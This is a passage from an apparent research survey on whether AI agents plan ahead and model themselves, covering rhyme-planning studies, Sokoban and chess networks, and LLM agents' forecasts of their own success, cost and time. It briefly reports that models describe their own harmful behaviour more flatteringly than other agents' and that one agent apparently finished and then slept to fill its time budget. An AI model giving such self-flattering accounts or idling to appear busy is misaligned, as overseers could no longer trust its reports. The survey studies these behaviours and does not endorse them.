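Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending made it attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

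The researchers then replaced the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the change, then had the model finish both with the change applied. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the words it had written under the change had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

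Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference at a single position near the end of the first line. Except for those worst at rhyming, the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

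To test whether steering had also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill the gap. The model could infer the missing word only from the rest of the second line. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When given lines written under steering, they chose the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

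In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, store the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at the next position. But replacing the activations at the line break redirected the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% of the time in each of the other 13 models.

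| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | How they tested the lead-up | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line | Whether changed lines made the new rhyme easier to reach, with the first line in view | The rhyme changes in larger models, with little sign of preparation |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Activations at the first line's last word or the line break | Whether the second line alone suggests the rhyme | The rhyme and the lead-up both change |
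| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Activations at the last word or the line break | No test | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences in method. Hanna and Ameisen let the model see the first line while it finished the second. A model that rhymes well can end almost any line with a suitable word, so a helpful lead-up may make little difference. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive because only the lead-up can indicate the rhyme.

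The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, Gemma2 9B is writing about a sturdy brick house and has reached "And stood for years, enduring". It normally continues with "every trick", but it favours "sun and rain" when steered towards another rhyme. In this model, the rhyme affects word choice mainly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features that prepare short phrases, such as "in the night". When they used these features to steer the 14-billion-parameter model in ordinary prose, only about 10% of its outputs were coherent, contained the target word and led up to it suitably. Both studies' results fit a network that retrieves the rhyme late and then shapes the last few words around it.

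Ma and Rui's result concerns an earlier stage, because changing the activations at "brick" to those for "rain" in effect changes what the model has read. A model that planned nothing and looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme would respond the same way. The line break has no sound, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier in the text. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads (components that copy information from one position to another) account for most of this transfer.

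A model can write a good lead-up without this transfer because it can attend to the first line's last word at any time. Ma and Rui's negative results therefore don't contradict Maar and colleagues' positive ones. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't rely on it and Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B does. Ma and Rui's patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, but their larger steering experiment gave the same pattern for the biggest model in each family.

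The studies give good evidence that open language models plan over a few words. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word a whole line ahead still comes mostly from the Claude 3.5 Haiku examples. None of the three later studies tested a frontier model, and there are reasons to expect such models to plan more. In ordinary pretraining, the text always supplies the correct preceding words, so a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" is still given "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from the words it generated.

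### A Sokoban player that revises its plans

Games make planning easier to study, because an early move can ruin a later one. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure, but it does three rounds of internal computation before each move.

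Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only the activations at the matching position in the network, but they did far better than probes that used the board. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed routes that led the boxes to the targets.

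As the network computed, it extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, it first represented a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. During training, the representations became readable around when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

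To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the network represented the long route, and counted how often the agent solved the level by taking that route. For comparison, they made random changes of a similar size. The table shows the success rates for changes to each of the network's three layers.

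| Layer | Agent walks the long way | With random changes | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence than the rhyme studies provide, because the changes altered the agent's behaviour over many moves. It is less certain that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. The evidence for this is mainly examples in which the network drops a bad route, and a learned rule for repairing broken routes might produce the same behaviour.

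### Later moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine trained much like AlphaZero. Its network normally guides a search, but it also plays well without one, choosing a move after processing the position once. Erik Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that the network represents later moves even without search. They studied puzzles with one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

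The network has a separate position for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues found that changing the activations at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on whether the network chose the right first move. They also found an attention head that passes information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. The network thus meets both conditions for latent planning, since its representation of a later move affects the move that leads up to it.

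*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. Changing the activations at the fifth move's square affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the pattern of captures. Probes could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and it seems to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks. Probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but changing the activations at the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect.

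The network seems to consider more than one line of play. In a study of alternative moves in 609 puzzles, Cruz found that disrupting the squares that matter for one line often led the network to choose the other.

Looking ahead correctly does not guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, at each layer, the move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped there. In many puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half ended in checkmate, and 87% involved giving up material.

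The look-ahead was working in these puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. Changing the activations at the third move's square still affected the probability of the right first move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the result rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

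Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour safe play, such as reducing the opponent's threats. When they steered the network to give those threats less weight, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

The training objective doesn't explain the mistake. The network learns to imitate a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave 93% of its visits to the winning move on average. A preference for safety probably helps in most games and carries over to rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

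### Predicting oneself or solving the problem

A network that represents its own third move may be predicting what it will do, or it may be working out a good line of play. For a strong player, the move it will make and the good move are usually the same.

In Sokoban, the represented moves carry information about the agent itself, because a level can have many solutions and the probes identify the one that this agent will carry out. The representation is therefore a self-model in the broad sense. However, it works more like Anscombe's shopping list than the detective's record, because the agent's behaviour changed to match when the researchers changed the representation.

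In the forgotten chess puzzles, the network doesn't play the first move of the winning line, so the third move it represents is a poor forecast of the game, though it does predict what the network would do after playing that first move. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in which the network, once given the right first move, would put a probability of more than 50% on each of its own later moves in the line. A planner needs this kind of conditional forecast to evaluate its first step.

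Testing positions in which the network would start a winning line and then blunder would help distinguish the two explanations. A prediction of the network's own moves would include the blunder, while a solution would include the move it should have played. The forgotten puzzles can't be used for this test, because the selection excludes positions where the network would probably make a mistake later.

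A language model's representation of a later word may be a prediction about the text rather than about the model itself. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text that other people wrote, and "rabbit" is a likely ending for the couplet whoever is writing it. Hanna and Ameisen observe that the features involved seem to represent the word in general, and respond to it outside planning as well. Nothing in them marks the word as one the model itself will write. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require a model to predict its own output either, whereas CoPE explicitly trains an agent to predict its own next actions.

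The representation can still be accurate about the model's own output, because it helps cause that output. For example, after the researchers inserted "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku, the activations correctly indicated a word that no reader of the first line would have predicted. The representation can also be very coarse, since a model finishing a couplet may need to represent only the rhyming sound until the last few words of the line.

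## How well language-model agents predict their own success

An agent that chooses which tasks to take on needs to predict whether it will succeed at them. Researchers test this ability by showing the agent a task, asking for its probability of success before it starts, and later comparing its forecasts with the results.

A forecaster can be good in one way and bad in another. Suppose two agents each attempt ten jobs and complete five.

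| Agent | Forecast for each job it completes | Forecast for each job it fails | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 95% | 85% | 90% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, since half of the jobs it rates at 50% succeed, but its forecasts don't distinguish jobs that will succeed from jobs that will fail. Agent B's forecasts distinguish them perfectly, though they are too high by 40 points on average. Someone who knows B's record can still use its forecasts, by assigning it only the jobs it rates at 95%. Knowing A's record wouldn't make its forecasts useful for choosing jobs.

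The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and agent B scores 1.

### Single tasks and work contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, the models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers switched reasoning off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast. Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did, although most discriminated better than chance between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. More capable models generally forecast no better,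 except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each more capable model and discrimination seemed to improve. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row. It could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if its code was correct and losing $1 if it was not. Each model could solve half of the tasks on average, so it would earn nothing by accepting or declining every contract, but 50 cents per contract if it predicted perfectly which tasks it could solve.

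By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and made roughly nothing. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more mainly because they declined more contracts, since they got only slightly better at telling likely successes from likely failures. Declining at random would have earned them nothing, so they must have started acting on a difference between tasks that they could already partly detect.

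Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' decisions fitted their forecasts. At any given level of earnings, a single cut-off in a model's stated probability of success predicted nearly all of its decisions. The cut-off was above 50% because the models were risk-averse. The researchers conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the forecasts, and that the problem was the forecasts. This is a fairly weak test of rationality, since the researchers chose the cut-offs to fit the decisions. Each model also wrote its forecast just before its decision in the same response, which probably made the two agree more.

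The contracts didn't require much self-knowledge either. The researchers built them from tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, so a model could have sorted the tasks by difficulty without knowing anything particular about itself.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

The third experiment used 499 multi-step software problems, with a new forecast after every step. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

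*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. One copy of each model did the work, and a separate copy, which could read the files but not run the code, forecast the chance of success. The table shows each model's average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks completed | Before the work | Reviewing the finished code | Reviewing it for bugs |
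|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished code, although the reviewer had more information. Plausible code may distract the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task, the forecast before the work gave a 45% chance of success because the forecaster lacked the exact names that a browser's dark-mode setting required. The reviewer then gave a sensible-looking solution an 82% chance, but it failed. However, the differences in AUROC aren't statistically significant. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42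 to 0.67 afterwards.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. With GPT, estimates fell by 11 points for good code and 12 for bad code, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. With Claude, they fell by 8 points for good code and 16 for bad code, and with Gemini by 5 and 18. The larger drops for bad code suggest that the reviewers found real problems, but these differences aren't significant either.

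As the work went on, the copies' confidence fell, whether or not the work was going well. Claude's average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through and 37% at the halfway point, much closer to its true success rate of 27%. Its calibration had improved, but its AUROC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52, so its forecasts barely distinguished successes from failures. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the Claude Sonnet models had become more confident. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues took forecasts from the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used an outside copy and told it to look for signs of confusion.

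Final judgements can be much more informative in other kinds of work. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models stated their confidence at every step while searching the web for answers to hard questions. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. A searching agent can check its answer against each clue in the question, which gives it more evidence than a code reviewer has without the hidden tests.

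The halfway forecasts were poor partly because the agents often changed direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in its current line of search is a poor guide to the result if it is about to drop that line. To forecast its success, the agent would have to predict what it will try next and how well that will work.

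Overconfidence persists in some newer models. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) reported forecasts that models made before starting tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder benchmark, the models' forecasts fell less than their success rates did, so the errors grew by two or three points.

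### What the error costs

Suppose a job pays 10 if the agent succeeds and costs 5 to attempt. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected gain is 10*p* − 5, so the agent should accept if *p* is above one half. For finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex put its chance of success at 0.73, but its true chance was 0.35. It would therefore expect to gain 2.3 from the job but would lose 1.5 on average. Its average forecast before the work was 0.70, which would lead it to expect a gain of 2 and still lose 1.5.

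Believing the probability of success is 0.73 when it is 0.35 leads to a bad decision only if an attempt costs between 3.5 and 7.3. If an attempt costs 2, the job is worth taking at either probability, and if it costs 8, the job isn't worth taking at either.

Better calibration alone would stop the losses but earn the agent nothing. If the agent correctly gave every job a probability of 0.35, it would decline them all. If it could also tell which jobs it would complete, it would accept 35 in every 100 and gain 5 on each, an average of 1.75 per job offered. Current forecasts have an AUROC of about 0.6, so an agent using them would achieve little of that gain.

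### Self-knowledge or a judgement about the task

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, and then tested the predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change their answers. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that it would use certain built-in functions in a program, but used them in only one of five attempts.

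A model can score high on these tests without being good at predicting its own answers. If edits change its answer only 5% of the time, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a simple rule of this kind, and find that current models beat it by a limited margin.

A model can beat that rule without using any information about itself, for example by basing its forecast on how hard the question looks or how AI systems usually respond to such questions. A useful control is to test whether someone else can forecast the model's behaviour equally well. *Strangers to Themselves* applied this control to twelve models and model settings, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, in nine tests of behaviour such as giving in to a user's pushback. The table shows how well different forecasts matched a model's behaviour.

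| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

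Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 points lower than those of AI agents in general.

Forecasts of success show a similar pattern. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict, from an exam question alone, whether each model would answer it correctly. The two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and they were also about equally good at predicting Llama's.

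But this control can hide real self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or from another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations gave better predictions for factual questions but not for mathematics. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they recall, while a hard maths problem is hard for most of them. The advantage was modest, and all the predictions were much less accurate on these questions than on the full set.

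Some evidence points more strongly towards self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour better than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. Similarity could also explain why models in the fine-tuning experiment predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a later argument that models generally predict similar models better, and that each model is most similar to itself.

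A developer choosing which jobs to give a model can use an accurate forecast of its success from any source, including a stronger model. But judging how hard a question looks isn't enough to predict success. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) finds that models' difficulty ratings only weakly predict which questions those same models will get wrong.

### Forecasts of cost and time

An agent also has to forecast what an attempt will cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models inspect coding tasks and estimate how many tokens they would need. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models tended to guess too low. Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies by chance. Among four runs of the same model on the same task, the most expensive typically used about twice as many tokens as the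 cheapest. The forecast itself can also be expensive. It cost more than twice as much as the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. *TokenCast* (2026) avoids this expense by using a separate predictor, which updates its estimate from the record of the agent's work without calling a language model.

Agents are also slow to recognise that they are going to fail. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed their own recorded runs. At each step, they estimated how much more of the budget the task would need or declared it impossible. In failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models that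 completed the most tasks weren't reliably the best at these forecasts.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and found that they mostly overestimated how long a task would take, whereas people usually underestimate it.

An agent can also control its running time instead of predicting it. When told to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. Astra didn't always use the time well, however, and in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, it seemed to finish its work and then slept.

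### Training better forecasts

Training can improve forecasts of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to how the whole attempt ended. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main part of the reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². For an agent whose true chance of success is *p*, this averages

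$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(c-Y)^2\big]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time on every task would average 0.77 for stating 0.35 and 0.63 for stating 0.73. Where its chances differ between tasks, it earns more by giving each task its own probability, so the reward favours discrimination as well as calibration.

On simulated household tasks, training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the agent less successful. The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It remained much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which it would need to do to decide whether to start again.

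In other experiments, some of the apparent foresight came from simpler cues. When Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs of household tasks, its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68, but a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79, probably because longer runs tend to fail.

Training also improved cost forecasts, but less fully. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether a task was still feasible, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%, but its estimated ranges for the remaining cost contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

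Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is meant to predict. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour partly learned to describe how they had behaved before the fine-tuning. But Zeng and colleagues improved self-prediction in three model families using answers recorded before training, and updating those answers as the model changed made no significant difference.

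## Whether competence over long horizons requires a model of one's own behaviour

Language-model agents now complete long tasks while predicting their own success poorly, so they seem to manage without much self-knowledge. Yet a simple argument suggests that any agent competent over many steps must have a model of its own behaviour:

1. The worth of a first step depends on the steps that follow it.
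2. So a competent agent's first step must be sensitive to its later steps.
3. To be sensitive to its later steps, the agent needs a representation of them.
4. A representation of the agent's own later steps is a self-model.

Premise 1 is true of many tasks but not all. In the mountain race, the ridge is the better trail only for a runner who will turn uphill more than three-quarters of the time. In some other tasks, the same first step is best whatever the agent does afterwards. A long task can also have a short effective horizon.

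Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "sensitive" could mean that the first step suits the agent's later steps, or that it would change if those steps changed. Being good at one fixed task requires only the first kind of sensitivity. A runner who always takes the ridge and then turns uphill wins every race, even if she would still take the ridge after an injury that made her turn downhill. She needs the second kind only if her later behaviour varies.

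### Habits that fit together without a forecast

Premise 3 fails for some trained agents. Suppose a program's whole policy is a table with three entries, one for the choice of trail and one for the fork on each trail. It starts by choosing at random, and after each win, training makes the choices it made more likely. At first it wins half the time on the ridge and three times in four in the forest, so training favours the forest. But the program also learns to turn uphill on the ridge. Once it does so more than three times in four, it wins more often on the ridge than in the forest, and the entry for the choice of trail shifts towards the ridge, provided the program still tries the ridge now and then.

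The finished table lists "ridge" for the start and "uphill" for the fork. At the start, the program looks up only the first entry, which contains nothing about the fork. Its later steps shaped its first one during training, through the prizes it won.

A table like this can't help an agent handle goals it has never encountered. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a formula for how fast the number of possible goals grows. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the formula implies on the order of 10<sup>300</sup> goals that offer two alternatives of up to five stages each. No agent can store a first step for every goal, so an agent has to work out its first step from something smaller. It might do so by representing its later steps, as the Sokoban agent does even though nobody built a planner into it. But this argument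 is about what is practical, and it doesn't rule out other ways.

### A solution written on paper

Premise 4 is doubtful too. Suppose a delivery robot carries written directions to turn left at the fountain and right at the bank. The directions represent its later steps and affect its first one, but they contain nothing about this robot in particular. They solve the problem of making the delivery, and they would be the same for any robot making it, including one that sometimes misses a turning because of a faulty wheel.

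One way to distinguish a self-model from a solution to the task is to change the agent and keep the world the same. The same solution might still be correct, but a self-model would have to change to stay accurate. Directions that the robot reliably follows still count as a self-model in the broad sense, because they carry information about what it will do. In that sense, the argument holds for agents that represent their later steps, but it establishes little more than that such an agent has a plan and keeps to it.

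The difference matters when the agent does not act optimally. For example, the route along the cliff edge is a bad one for an agent that sometimes moves at random. Such an agent could predict its own missteps or, like SARSA, learn values that already account for the falls without representing any particular misstep.

### What a general agent must know about the world

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* comes closest to proving that competence requires a model. It applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of stages, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of stages is the goal's depth, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal. A general agent's probability of achieving any goal up to depth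 *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability for that goal.

In the proof, an experimenter learns about such an agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. The experimenter asks it to push the door ten times and to choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so a perfect robot pursues "more than *k*" while *k* is 2 or less and switches when *k* reaches 3. From this switch, the experimenter can conclude that the door opens about three times in ten, although the robot never stated this.

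If *p* is the true probability of a transition and *p̂* is the estimate recovered in this way, then

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when *n* is 11 and at most 0.07 when *n* is 101. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent (δ = 0.9), the limit is also 0.07 when *n* is 901. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on very deep goals. Its model can still have large relative errors for transitions that rarely happen.

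The paper also tested the method on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition of a general agent. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This requirement does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To reach a state on its next move, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to get it there. The paper proves that even a perfect one-step agent's choices put no useful bound on any single transition probability.

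The theorem recovers a model of the environment, which gives the chance that a given action in a given state leads to another state. It doesn't recover a model of the agent or show that the agent uses the information to plan. A matching theorem about the agent's own behaviour would be trivial, because anyone who can query the policy can already read off what the agent will do. The paper makes a similar criticism of the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that whatever controls a system must model it. That theorem treats a fixed response to each state as a model, so even a policy that takes the same action in every state could count as one.

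The robot at the door compares two of its own prospects, but in both cases it would go to the door and push it. If the robot gave up early on one run in five, whatever the door did, both chances of success would fall by a fifth and their order would stay the same. The robot therefore needs to know about the door but not about itself. If it were a poor climber, it would need to know that when choosing between pushing the door and climbing through a window. The definition of a general agent largely rules out such a weakness, since it requires the agent to be close to the best possible at every goal up to the given depth.

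### The extension to partial observation

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that see only part of their surroundings. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the alternatives by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that see everything and don't randomise. The robot might choose between betting that the door will open on a single push and betting that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, it stays shut for three in a row 34% of the time and for four in a row 24% of the time. A perfect robot would therefore bet on three shut pushes over one opening, but on one opening over four shut pushes. Those two choices are enough to infer that the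 door's chance of opening on each push is between 0.276 and 0.318.

In Cifuentes's proof, an agent that can't see where it is acts optimally by making one deliberate move, which picks an alternative, and then moving at random forever. There is no time limit, so random moves will eventually bring the robot to the door and make it push as often as the goal requires, with the door still opening on 30% of pushes. This agent is optimal at goals of any depth built in this way, and the only thing it needs to know about its later behaviour is that it will keep moving. Cifuentes cautions that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick.

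### When an agent must know how well it will do

The same method does extract a self-model if one alternative relies on the agent and the other doesn't. Suppose an agent can do a job itself, succeeding with probability *q*, or hand it to a contractor who succeeds with a known probability *x*. As *x* rises, the agent switches at some point *x*<sub>0</sub> from doing the job to handing it over. If *x*<sub>0</sub> is above *q*, the agent keeps some jobs that the contractor would do better, and if it is below *q*, the agent gives away jobs it would do better itself. In either case it can lose up to the distance between the two numbers. An agent that never loses more than ε in such choices must therefore satisfy

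$$|x_0-q|\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

A competent agent delegates a job when a contractor is more likely to succeed than it is, so the point at which it switches to delegating is an estimate of its own success rate. Competence at delegating therefore requires a self-model, in the same sense that general competence requires a world model. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time but believes it succeeds 73% of the time would turn away a contractor who succeeds 70% of the time. But the self-model can be a single number for each job, with no information about how the agent will do it.

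### Expecting good choices without knowing them

A beginner watching a chess grandmaster play a club member can be confident that the grandmaster will win, but she can't predict the moves. If she could, she could play as well as the grandmaster. Chess ratings can also be used to predict results without predicting moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

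An agent is in the beginner's position when its later self will know more or will have thought for longer. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge, who held that people can't foresee what a superhuman intelligence will do. Good's theorem relies on such a forecast. The agent assumes that it will choose well after any result, but it doesn't know which result it will get, so it doesn't know what it will choose.

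An agent's expectation that its later choices will be good by its present standards still needs support, because a naive planner mistakenly expects the same. A good record in similar situations would be a reason to trust the expectation, and so would evidence that the later self will want the same things.

Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that act only on mathematical proof, for which trust in a later self is hard to justify. Such an agent could justify this trust by proving that whatever its later self proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. An agent that proved this for every statement could therefore prove false ones. Agents that rely on track records avoid this problem, although their trust can be misplaced.

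### An oracle with no concept of itself

Some researchers have tried to design capable systems without self-prediction, mainly for safety. Steven Byrnes proposed one in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). The system would learn to predict data from the internet, but nothing in its world model would have a special status as "me". It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project, without concluding that it is that project. To find a treatment for a disease, a user would ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, and then follow the steps in that scenario.

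Byrnes hoped that a system with no idea that it existed would have no reason to manipulate anyone. He thought it could compete with other kinds of AI because prediction alone can teach a system so much. But he considered it incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system has a special concept of its own actions. He noted that a self-unaware system turned into an agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to the model. As an oracle, the system can produce long plans without predicting its own behaviour only because people carry the plans out, so it has to predict what those people will do.

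One commenter objected that a system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, and that nobody knows how to stop a trained system from learning that it does. Byrnes partly agreed about two weeks later. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he wrote that denying a system information about its own workings might make it harder to build a good world model, since it is useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He also decided that an oracle could be safe without being self-unaware, and he later lost enthusiasm for the wider approach.

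### An agent that can't influence its later self

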